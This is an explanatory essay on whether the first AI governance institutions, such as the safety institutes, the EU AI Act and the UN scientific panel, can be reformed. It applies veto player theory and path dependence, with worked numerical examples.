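# Can the first AI governance institutions be reformed once their flaws appear?

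## What are the first AI governance institutions, and how could they turn out to be flawed?

AI governance covers the norms, laws, procedures and organisations that affect how people research, build, release and use artificial intelligence. This definition follows *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI. Until recently, most AI governance was advisory. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) surveyed the institutions that dealt specifically with AI and found mostly forums for non-binding principles. It suggested that a European AI agency might appear within ten years, and the European Commission had an AI Office in less than three.

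Between late 2023 and the end of 2025, governments set up public institutes to test the most advanced AI models, passed the first binding AI laws, opened a treaty for signature and created a scientific panel at the United Nations. They did this quickly and on thin evidence, so some of the design will surely prove wrong. The European Commission, for example, set up its AI Office "as a matter of urgency", before the EU had adopted the law that the Office was created to enforce.

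### The institutions

Political scientists use the word "institution" for rules and standing procedures as well as organisations. A body with staff and a budget is an institution, and so is a compute threshold set in law. Such a threshold is an amount of computation used in training, above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. A yearly meeting at which governments receive a report is an example of a standing procedure.

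Britain moved first, founding the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as a state body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for doing so. The government established it through a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), rather than an Act of Parliament. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, which the AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, read as part of a turn towards defence and national security. The AI Security Institute still describes itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

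The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in the same year, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the institute survived the change from the Biden to the Trump administration with a new name and a new mission. It has since been renamed again, and its name now includes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre tests commercial systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies.

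The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, is binding law in every member state. The European Commission's *AI Act*, the official online guide to the law, describes four levels of risk, from uses the Act bans to uses it leaves mostly alone. The AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, rests on a much lighter legal instrument. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made it part of one of the Commission's departments from 21 February 2024.

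In the United States, the binding rules written for developers of the largest models have come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both became law in 2025. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They are ordinary state statutes, and Congress could override them.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must write a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of the evidence. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments and other stakeholders. Neither body may deal with military AI. The panel first met on 3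 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The first full Dialogue opened in Geneva that July. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) previewed it as an attempt to regulate a technology that is moving faster than its rules.

Finally, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, but it does not bind anyone yet. In October 2026, the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, meaning that it had formally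 consented to be bound.

### Five kinds of flaw

The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 explains why the first rules will contain mistakes. Governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that evidence may become clear only after the chance to use it has passed, as the panel warned in the press release behind Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). So governments have to base their decisions on guesses. Most of what critics of the present institutions complain about falls under five ways these guesses can go wrong.

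The simplest flaw is measuring the wrong thing. A safety institute judges a model by evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do, and a test may miss an ability the model has. In the founding paper for its institute, the UK government warned that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities, and it named an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. Any rule that relies on these scores will have the same error. A compute threshold has a similar weakness, since it treats the amount of training computation as a sign of danger.

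Lawmakers can also miss a source of risk. The first eight bans in the AI Act, in effect since February 2025, cover practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. None named "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake sexual images, so the EU added a ninth ban for these in a 2026 amendment. Such apps were on the market years before the Act passed, so the omission was more a gap in the drafting than a failure to predict new technology. A wholly new danger would be harder to foresee. The Commission did expect some surprises, and it gave the AI Office the task of watching for "unforeseen risks" from general-purpose models.

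The Council of Europe convention is the clearest example of wrong membership. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have signed it, but China and India have not. Chinese companies build advanced models and release them for anyone to download, and the US centre thought one of these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026, important enough to assess. China's absence is not very surprising, since the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it leaves a large share of the world's AI development outside the only treaty on the subject.

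An institute could also have too little power to act on the dangers its staff see. The British institute "is not a regulator", according to its founding paper, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. In the United States, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The American centre, CAISI, seems to have tested one of them days earlier. Its findings had little influence on the decision, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, because nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. Weakness may also help, because companies hand over their models voluntarily and might be less forthcoming with an agency that could punish them.

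The fifth flaw is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by outside testers they select. Testers who hope for another contract have a reason to be lenient. Political control may be another route to capture. In November 2026 an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that staff at the US centre now answer informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would mute findings in deference to the tech industry, while others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and money. The evidence of capture is circumstantial so far, and the story relies on two anonymous former officials.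 It also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, though NIST's website still lists the assessment of GLM-5.2, which suggests that publication has not stopped completely.

Some of these flaws will probably be harder to repair than others. Few people have a stake in keeping a bad measurement, but giving a weak body more power means restricting someone who will probably object. In a captured body, the people best placed to block the repair are those who benefit from the flaw.

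People also look for different flaws. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the Biden administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" and refers to removing "onerous regulations". On this view, AI rules are typically too strict. That complaint fits within the five kinds of flaw, since a threshold that catches harmless models also measures the wrong thing. But it means that fixing an institution will sometimes require loosening its rules.

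### Reform, abolition and durability

Reform changes an institution's rules, powers or membership to correct a recognised flaw. Abolition ends the institution, along with whatever it did well. When President Trump returned to office in 2025, he abolished much of the existing US AI governance, which the White House said he had "eliminated". He kept the US AI Safety Institute but changed its mission. Whether that was reform depends on whether the old mission was a flaw, and the Biden and Trump administrations disagree about that.

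An institution is reformable if a known procedure can correct it soon enough to matter for the problem. That time limit is hard to meet for AI. If governments needed eight years to amend a rule, and the models it describes went out of use after one, the rule would not be reformable in any useful sense, even though it had an amendment procedure.

Durability is an institution's ability to survive attempts to weaken or abolish it. It is easy to confuse with being hard to reform, because the same obstacles often produce both. The AI Office has few such obstacles. The Commission created it by its own decision, whose preamble notes that the decision may be revised once the AI Act is law. This makes errors in the Office's design easy to fix, but a later Commission with less interest in AI safety could cut back the Office's tasks in much the same way.

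An institution that nobody can correct keeps its errors, and people go on obeying rules that no longer match the danger. But an institution that anyone can change gives no lasting protection. Companies have little reason to spend money complying with a rule they expect to disappear after the next election, and good engineers have little reason to work for the institution.

A bill in the US Congress shows the trade-off in practice. In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the US centre into law (Roll Call, 2026). A president could then no longer abolish the centre simply by reorganising a department, but Congress would have to act again to correct anything the statute got wrong. The bill's drafters seem to have had this in mind, because the text also orders a study of whether the centre should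 leave NIST and whether it needs more authority and money. Protecting a body's existence in law while leaving its details open is one way to get some durability and some flexibility.

### Rules that stick and rules that vanish

The first of two opposite worries is that early rules will stick. Stix argues that an institution is difficult to change once governments establish it, and that its influence reaches beyond its original task because officials surprised by events turn to the bodies and legal texts they already have. Early choices therefore "constrain or catalyse" later ones. This matters more because experts disagree about how AI will progress, which makes it hard to design institutions for it in advance. Stix wrote before any of the institutions described above existed and drew on research about institutions in general, so the argument is a prediction about AI bodies.

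People who want fewer rules have a related concern, that rules will pile up. The White House defends its executive order of December 2025 as protection against the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that differing state laws would create. People with this concern favour removing rules, whereas Stix asks for more care when institutions are founded.

The second worry is that the rules will disappear. Transformer argued for writing the US centre into law so that it "can't be easily swept away by a hostile administration". The concern extends beyond the administration's opponents, since the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican. Bodies can also decline without anyone abolishing them. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former AI negotiator at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns that scientific panels "lose authority and wither" when the balance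 between scientific independence and political support fails.

A single proposal can raise both worries. In June 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a broad federal framework that would write existing programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The draft would have made the US centre more durable, but it would also have suspended state rules of the kind that California and New York had just passed. According to Transformer, the override clause all but ended the draft's chances in that Congress because most Democrats found it too broad. The existing arrangement survived, flaws included, because too few of the people who had to agree to the change did so.

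## How does the number of parties who must agree decide whether a rule can change?

Veto player theory is based on how many parties must agree to a change and how far apart their preferences are. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed it to compare national governments in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and extended it in the book *Veto Players* (2002). Most of the evidence comes from parliaments, but the logic applies to any group that has to agree before a rule changes, including the members of a treaty.

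A veto player is a person, body or state whose agreement is needed to change a rule. An ordinary law in the United States needs the House, the Senate and the president, so Tsebelis counts three veto players. Each party in a coalition government is usually one too. The status quo is the rule that stays in force if the veto players don't agree on a change. The winset is the set of alternatives that all the veto players prefer to the status quo. When the winset is empty, the rule stays as it is, even if many people think it is mistaken. When the winset is small, only small changes can pass, and negotiators may decide they aren't worth the effort.

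### A worked example

Suppose three states have a treaty that sets how strictly advanced AI models are tested, on a scale from 0 to 100. The lenient state wants 30, the middle state 50 and the strict state 80. The current rule is 40. Suppose also, as Tsebelis does, that each state prefers whichever of two options is closer to the number it wants.

The lenient state wants 30, 10 points below the existing rule of 40, so it accepts anything between 20 and 40. The middle state wants 50, so it accepts anything between 40 and 60. The strict state accepts anything above 40. Only the existing rule is acceptable to all three, so no change passes if the treaty requires unanimity. If two votes of three are enough, the middle and strict states can outvote the lenient one and choose anything between 40 and 60.

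Under unanimity, the same deadlock holds for every rule between 30 and 80, because any increase moves the rule further from what the lenient state wants and any decrease moves it further from what the strict state wants. Political scientists call such a range the core, which Tsebelis and Nardi define in *constitutional length* as the points that a given voting procedure cannot upset.

Now suppose the treaty applies only to models above a compute threshold, and developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation. The text is unchanged, but the protection it gives has fallen from 40 to 10. All three states want more protection than that, and all would accept any level between 10 and 50.

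| | Strictness wanted | Accepts when the rule is at 40 | Accepts when the rule is at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient state | 30 | 20 to 40 | 10 to 50 |
| Middle state | 50 | 40 to 60 | 10 to 90 |
| Strict state | 80 | 40 to 100 | 10 to 100 |
| All three | | only 40 | 10 to 50 |
| Any two of the three | | 40 to 60 | 10 to 90 |

A large enough flaw can therefore allow a reform that was impossible while the rule worked tolerably well. But the reform can go no further than the least demanding player will accept. According to Ganghof's (2003) *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, a player who wants *x* when the rule is at *q* accepts anything between *q* and 2*x* − *q*. For the lenient state the ceiling is 60 − *q*, so each one-point drop in *q* raises the ceiling by one point.

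If protection slips from 40 to 32, the middle and strict states can both see that the rule is failing, but the lenient state is happier with the new level and will refuse to tighten anything. All three will agree to a repair only once protection falls below 30, and the repair will be modest at first. At 25, they could agree on nothing above 35. So even if the amendment procedure is quick, years may pass between most members recognising a flaw and all of them wanting it fixed.

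In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis argues that veto players who want very different things can change only an "anachronistic" status quo, one that all of them want to move in the same direction. They may all want to loosen a rule. If the rule had become as strict as 95, all three states would agree to loosen it, but only as far as 65, because the strict state would object to anything looser. A government that finds AI rules onerous would then have to wait for the most demanding member to agree to a change.

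Unanimity also protects a good rule. With the rule at 70, the lenient state cannot get it lowered because the strict state would refuse. If two votes were enough, the lenient and middle states could lower it to any level above 30.

### Number, distance and cohesion

Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, because the new player can only refuse changes the others would have accepted. But it may leave the winset unchanged. Without the middle state in the example, the other two would still agree on no change when the rule is at 40, and on anything from 10 to 50 when it is at 10. Under what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, a player whose preferences lie between those of the others adds no obstacle to change.

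The proof uses the point halfway between the existing rule and a proposal. States on the proposal's side of that point prefer the proposal, and states on the other side prefer the existing rule. If the lenient and strict states are both on the proposal's side, any state between them must be too.

A French president can refuse to sign the government's ordinances but cannot veto a law that parliament passes. Tsebelis points out that this power makes no difference when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. When the Socialist François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which needed the agreement of one fewer veto player.

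A treaty can add ten members with moderate preferences without becoming harder to change, but a single new member with an extreme preference can make change much harder. If a fourth state that wanted only 15 joined the example, the highest level all members would accept in place of the current 10 would drop from 50 to 20. The new state would reject anything above 20 because it would be further from 15 than the current rule is. The number of members still matters indirectly, because a larger group is more likely to include an extreme one. Real agreements also cover several issues at once, and it is hard for a state to fall between the others on all of them. A state might be moderate about how strict testing should be but refuse to let foreign inspectors see its companies' models.

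Cohesion is how much the members of a collective veto player, such as a parliament, agree among themselves. Change is easier in a divided chamber that decides by simple majority than in a united one, because a proposer can put together different majorities. Tsebelis uses this to explain why Congress passed small changes to American healthcare after President Clinton's ambitious plan had failed. When a body needs more than a simple majority, division instead makes the necessary votes harder to find. His example is the US Senate, where opponents can hold up a bill that has majority support unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end the debate.

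Absences can also raise the share of votes a proposal needs. If a rule requires the votes of half of all members and a third of them stay away, a proposal needs three quarters of those present. The leaders of the European Parliament concentrated floor votes on Wednesdays because of this problem. It also affects treaty amendments that must be ratified by a fixed share of the members, because a parliament that never votes has the same effect as one that votes no. Under consensus, however, a member who stays silent counts as agreeing.

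### Who writes the proposal

The winset is the set of rules that could pass. Which of them does pass depends partly on who controls the agenda, meaning who puts a proposal to the others to accept or reject. With the rule at 10, the lenient state would propose 30, the level it wants, and the other two would accept because they much prefer 30 to 10. The middle or strict state would propose something just under 50, so the new rule could differ by nearly 20 points depending on who proposes it.

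The proposer's advantage shrinks with the winset and disappears when the winset is empty. It is also smaller in treaty talks than in the example, because other members can usually amend a draft. Still, a veto gives a party only limited power if it cannot also make proposals. Tsebelis traces this idea to the Roman historian Livy, who described how the tribunes of the common people lost respect when they could only veto.

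Deadlock also gives power to the people who interpret the rules. Suppose the officials who run the testing treaty start reading its text as requiring 60. The strict state prefers this to 40 and will block any attempt to reverse it, so under unanimity the new reading stands. Any other reading between 30 and 80 would also stand. Tsebelis argues that this happened in the European Community, where governments decided unanimously from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. They agreed on little, and the European Court of Justice advanced integration through its judgments.

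The Single European Act of 1987 then brought in qualified majority voting, under which a large majority of governments' votes is enough to pass a measure. Hundreds of new measures followed, the members completed the single market within five years, and the Court became less active. The voting rule was probably not the only cause. Every government had to sign the Act, which suggests that all of them already wanted faster decisions. A group that requires unanimity can vote to end that requirement, but only once deadlock bothers even its most reluctant member.

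### The arithmetic of many signatures

Large memberships worry people because an amendment that every party must accept becomes less likely to pass as the number of parties grows. Suppose each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting an amendment. The chance that five parties all accept is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77 per cent. For 166 parties, roughly the membership of the World Trade Organization, it is about 0.02 per cent, or one in five thousand. For 166 parties to have an even chance of agreeing, each would have to be 99.6 per cent likely to accept.

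Governments don't decide independently, because they talk to each other, vote in regional blocs and react to the same events. If the 166 parties always voted as five blocs, the chance would be back at 77 per cent, and if they all moved together it would be 95. Proposers also adjust their drafts to win over likely objectors, which a fixed probability leaves out. And by the absorption rule, a proposal that satisfies the outermost members on an issue will satisfy the ones in between, so the outcome depends on far fewer than 166 decisions.

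Some links between governments make agreement less likely, though. A government may refuse because a rival has accepted. Each member of a large group may also notice that its signature is indispensable and hold out for a concession. If several do this at once, the amendment can fail even though nobody objects to its content. The 0.02 per cent figure is useless as a forecast, but it shows that a large group needs strong coordination to act unanimously.

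### Testing the theory

Tsebelis first tested his theory in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), which covered laws on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer significant laws. Ganghof found this unimpressive because the most divided governments passed only about one labour law fewer than single-party ones, and the result would not be statistically significant without four unusual governments, three of which stayed in office for a very long time.

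Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They recorded about 5,600 important reforms in 13 countries over 20 years from the mid-1980s, using more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a business research firm. They checked these reports against surveys by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). From election manifestos, they measured how far apart the most left-wing and most right-wing parties in each government were. They then compared this distance with the number of reforms per year, allowing for recessions, elections and lasting differences between countries. The data covered 291 country-years, averaging 17.7 reforms each.

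Across all governments, the distance between governing parties made no detectable difference. But in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left, moving from a very united to a very divided coalition cut the expected number of reforms by about 32 per cent. The effect appeared where every governing party can block a law, and it disappeared where the government had a party to spare or relied on votes from outside. This supports the basic logic of veto players and suggests that Tsebelis counted some parties as veto players when others could bypass them. He had found the same pattern in his smaller sample, so it is unlikely to be a chance result of how the data were divided.

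Governments passed about 26 per cent more reforms during recessions, which fits the idea that a worse status quo makes agreement easier. But the study counted reforms without measuring how far each one went, and a divided government could pass many minor measures.

Evidence closer to treaties is thinner. Angelova and colleagues mention a study by Boockmann of how 17 industrialised democracies ratified 52 conventions of the International Labour Organization, which did not support the theory. Researchers also disagree about national constitutions, and some have concluded that formal amendment rules do not matter at all. Tsebelis replied in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021) that they had misused their variables and chosen the wrong methods. In the *Introduction* (2025) to a later book, he writes that amendments emerge when existing rules keep "a wide variety of actors" from achieving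 their goals.

### Objections

Researchers cannot directly observe what a veto player wants, so they often infer it from how the player voted and then use it to explain the vote, which is circular. Ganghof adds that a shock can change what veto players want as well as the status quo. After the United States cut its top tax rates in 1986, Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand cut theirs too, although such parties did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. He thinks that finance ministers had changed their minds about what high rates would achieve. An AI disaster might also change what states want. If it persuaded the lenient state in the example to want 45, the three states could raise the rule from 40 to as much as 50 without any drift.

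This is a serious problem for statistical tests but a smaller one when analysing a particular institution. A treaty usually lists whose consent an amendment needs, and governments often state their positions in public. The absorption rule also helps, because only the outermost positions on each issue need to be known accurately. Ganghof concludes that the theory may be better as a framework for thinking than as a testable claim, which seems fair.

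Ganghof also doubts that players accept every improvement, however small. An opposition party may vote down a bill it mildly likes to deny the government a success, and governments presumably do the same to rival governments. He measures this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance a player will accept between the new rule and its own preferred rule, divided by the distance between the present rule and that preferred rule. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of one. If the lenient state's ratio were 0.6 and the present rule were at 10, the state would accept nothing above 42, compared with 50 under the simple theory.

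The biggest gap in the theory is probably that it leaves out deals in which one party gives another something in return for its agreement. In the earlier example, moving the rule from 40 to 50 costs the lenient state 10 points and gains the middle and strict states 10 each. If all three care equally about a point of strictness, the winners could compensate the loser, perhaps with access to advanced chips, and everyone would be better off. A review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, criticises Tsebelis for neglecting this and argues that a veto's owner can trade it for favours. Tsebelis admits in a footnote that such deals happen, but he leaves them out because they make almost any outcome possible, which prevents systematic analysis.

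That explains why he excludes side payments, but it does not show that they are rare. Side payments are limited because the winners need something to offer, others must believe their promise, and compensating one reluctant member encourages others to hold out. It seems best to treat the winset as the changes that could pass on their merits alone, and then to ask who could use side payments to get more passed.

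Others object that the theory predicts whether policy will be stable but not which way it will move. Tsebelis accepts this, comparing institutions to shells whose effects depend on who occupies them. Stability is the right thing to predict when asking whether a flawed rule can change at all. But a winset also contains poor repairs. If the rule is at 10, all three states would accept a cosmetic increase to 12 as well as a real one to 50.

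The set of veto players can also change. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) note that Denmark, Finland and Sweden abolished institutional veto players, a category that includes upper houses of parliament, while Australia and Germany have kept theirs. Reformers who cannot persuade a veto player sometimes remove it, but this normally requires a constitutional change, which has its own veto players.

### Are AI companies veto players?

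Companies have no vote on laws or treaties, so AI developers are not veto players under the formal definition. But Tsebelis applied the idea beyond parliaments and parties, noting that some countries give employers and unions a veto over wage agreements. He told researchers writing case studies to identify every relevant veto player. Ganghof also favours a broad count. However, a researcher who counts everyone with influence can explain any failure after the event. Ganghof describes a pensions study that split the executive of a powerful British government into several players to explain why the government made concessions.

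A sensible test is whether the old rule stays in force when the company refuses. For the safety institutes it often does, because neither the American centre nor its British counterpart can impose new terms on a developer that says no. Unlike a state under a treaty that requires unanimity, a developer can block only its own participation, and the institute can go ahead with the rest. But testing loses much of its value if the company that stays out has the most capable model.

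Under binding law, a developer has no veto. It can lobby against an amendment to the EU's AI Act, challenge it in court or keep a product out of Europe, but the amendment does not need its agreement to take effect. The developer can still influence the rule by changing what the veto players want. In the example of the three states, the rule is at 40 and two votes are enough to change it. If fear of losing a developer's products shifts the middle state's preferred rule from 50 to 35, a majority will loosen the rule instead of tightening it, as the developer wanted.

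A government can also remove a company's veto. Developers can refuse testing only while governments prefer voluntary agreements to compulsion, and the US did not need Anthropic's consent to impose export controls on its models.

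## Why do institutions become harder to change as they age?

Veto player theory does not consider a rule's age. If three states must agree to amend a treaty, that number is the same after thirty years. Age matters a great deal in path dependence, a second theory of why rules stick. Path dependence is a process in which early steps make it harder to switch later, so the order of events shapes the outcome. People adapt to a rule and would then lose something by giving it up.

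The two theories complement each other. In the earlier example, majority voting would have let the middle and strict states raise the testing rule from 40, because the middle state wanted 50. Suppose they delay the change for ten years, while the middle state's agencies and companies build their work around 40. The middle state may come to want 40 too. If so, no majority would support any other level, even though no state has gained a veto.

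### Red and black balls

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) introduced path dependence to political scientists with an example from the economist W. Brian Arthur. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is two in three. After a second red, it is three in four.

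Nobody can predict the final share of reds. After *n* draws, the number of reds drawn is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *n*. Any particular order of *k* red and *n* − *k* black draws has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders, so the probability of drawing *k* reds is 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*. An urn of 100 balls is as likely to end up with 99 reds as with 50.

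Within a single trial, though, the share soon settles. The first draw moves the share of red from 50 per cent to 67 or 33, but once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a draw moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a three in four chance of ending up in the majority. If red leads by nine balls to three after ten draws, that chance is about 97 per cent.

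The urn also shows why delay makes reform harder. After one red draw, a reformer can restore equal numbers by adding a single black ball, but with 750 reds and 250 blacks, it takes 500.

Pierson admits that this urn is a special case, because the chance of drawing a colour exactly equals its share of the balls. He thinks models with only two stable results are probably closer to social life. Neither colour in the urn is better than the other, so the model can explain why an outcome lasts but not whether it is bad.

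### Four sources of increasing returns

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Adopters with different tastes arrive in a random order. Once one technology is far enough ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it. The economy can then settle on a less efficient technology, which ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge.

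Under increasing returns, each step along a path makes the next step on the same path more attractive. Arthur traced this to four features of a technology and its users, and the economist Douglass North argued that all four apply to institutions.

The most obvious reason is set-up costs. Founding an organisation takes negotiations, a building and staff. Once its members have paid for these, giving it another task is cheaper than founding a rival from nothing. Officials, lawyers and regulated firms also become skilled at working with a particular rule, and lose some of that skill if it changes.

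Coordination effects arise when a rule is worth more to each person because others follow it too. A country that switched alone to driving on the other side of the road would gain little, even if that side were slightly safer. Expecting a rule to last can also help it last, because companies that expect it to stay will invest in complying with it and then have a reason to want it kept.

North thought the effect was strongest where many institutions depend on one another. He also observed that people adapt to bad institutions as readily as to good ones. If a society's rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates.

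Pierson adds that political authority, which markets mostly lack, can also make institutions harder to change. A group that wins power can rewrite the rules to favour itself, so a small early advantage may grow into a large one. In this way, a captured regulator could become harder to reform each year.

### Why politics corrects itself less than markets do

Firms that stick with a poor approach can lose workers to better employers and customers to new companies with better products. Political institutions rarely face this kind of competition. Voters and officials also lack a measure as clear as prices or profits for judging whether an institution is failing, and when they do notice a failure, they may not know which part of the institution caused it.

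Politicians also tend to focus on the short term. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term deficit in Social Security, the American public pension. Stockman refused to spend political capital on a problem that would arrive in 2010, calling it "some other guy's problem." The same calculation discourages institutional reform, since the burdens come at once and most of the benefits go to a later government.

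Finally, founders often make institutions hard to change on purpose. They worry that their opponents will soon be in power, and the political scientist Terry Moe pointed out that founders can often keep opponents from controlling an institution only by giving up control themselves. Founders may also gain by limiting their own power, as when a monarch attracts investment by giving parliament control over taxes.

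One advantage politics has over markets is that a government can order everyone to switch at the same moment, as Britain did when it adopted metric units. Pierson thinks this works mainly when the problem is coordination and switching is fairly easy.

His evidence that political organisations persist includes a study by Theda Skocpol of 58 American voluntary associations that had each enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population at some time, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 10 were still above that threshold a century or more after their founding, which is impressive, but the other 30 had fallen below it. The study also included only groups that had already succeeded, so large samples that include failed institutions give a better test.

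### The Collingridge dilemma and critical junctures

The British academic David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments could control it easily but do not understand its effects well enough to know what to control. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British Royal Commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

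A new AI law is easiest to rewrite before companies and officials have adapted to it, but that is also when lawmakers know least about its mistakes. Collingridge described the same problem with technologies. He advised decision makers to choose options they could easily correct and to keep looking for errors after choosing, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

The dilemma is worse the longer a flaw takes to appear and the faster people build their work around the rule. Lawmakers have plenty of time to fix a flaw that shows up within two years if people take twenty to do that, but they have none if the flaw appears only after people have done so.

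A critical juncture is a short period when several outcomes are possible and the choice made then has lasting effects. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) uses the example of the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce. Lords in eastern Europe held wages down and serfdom grew stronger, while in western Europe workers gained power and feudalism weakened. England's Parliament did pass a law against higher wages in 1351, though it largely failed, so Nagar and Eaves oversimplify when they write that western lords did not cap pay.

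Some scholars predict that AI will be another critical juncture, and that institutions in different countries will diverge more if the technology advances quickly and remains under the control of a few. Nobody can confirm this yet. Pierson argues that a shock is critical only if something keeps reproducing its results afterwards, and that a minor event at the right moment can matter as much as a plague. Whether the burst of institution-building between 2023 and 2025 was a critical juncture for AI governance therefore depends on what has developed around those institutions since.

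### Is lock-in to a bad option common?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are the best-known critics of path dependence. They began with its most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly beaten a faster layout called Dvorak because of an early lead. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was weak. If so, QWERTY is not good evidence that an early lead can lock in an inferior product.

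Liebowitz and Margolis, whose general argument Pierson sets out at length, hold that an error matters only if it is remediable, meaning that a feasible improvement exists. If decision makers chose as well as they could with what they knew, and nobody could have improved on the choice at an acceptable cost, Liebowitz and Margolis would not call the result inefficient, even if it looks regrettable in hindsight. They think remediable errors are rare because someone can profit from fixing them. For example, an investor who sees that a product will win in the long run can buy the patent and pay for its early losses.

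Pierson accepts remediability as a fair standard for judging policy, but not for explaining how societies came to differ. He also doubts that investors can fix institutions, because nobody can patent a better constitution or collect the gains from it. Such investment requires courts, property rights and capital markets, which are themselves institutions whose origins need explaining.

This reply seems right about the missing remedy. But it does not show how often politics gets stuck with an inferior rule, because Pierson gives reasons to expect lock-in without measuring how common it is. The critics' standard is also useful to reformers. A flawed rule may be worth keeping if the burden of replacing it would exceed the harm the flaw does, so reformers need to show that the change is worth making as well as that the rule is flawed.

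Another complaint is that the concept of path dependence has become too loose. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, wrote that the term had come to cover almost any process in which someone could claim to find increasing returns. A claim that an institution is locked in is not worth much unless it identifies who would bear the burden of switching and why that burden has grown.

### Change without a decisive moment

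Path dependence suggests that institutions stay stable for long periods, interrupted by rare shocks. The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen thought this picture left out most institutional change. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), they described four ways institutions change slowly.

Layering adds new rules beside old ones. In 1974 the US Congress created tax-advantaged individual retirement accounts and left Social Security in place. Private saving could then grow beside the public pension without Congress voting to cut the pension.

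Drift happens when a rule stays the same while circumstances change. A 2007 law raised the US federal minimum wage to $7.25 an hour in 2009. By 2025, Congress had not raised it again and prices had risen by about 50%, so it bought low-paid workers about a third less.

Conversion means using old rules or bodies for new ends. West African governments founded the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in 1975 to integrate their economies. Gray (2018) recounts in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* that ECOWAS achieved little on trade, turned to security in 1990 and intervened in Liberia's civil war. Many observers now consider its peacekeeping system the most effective in Africa.

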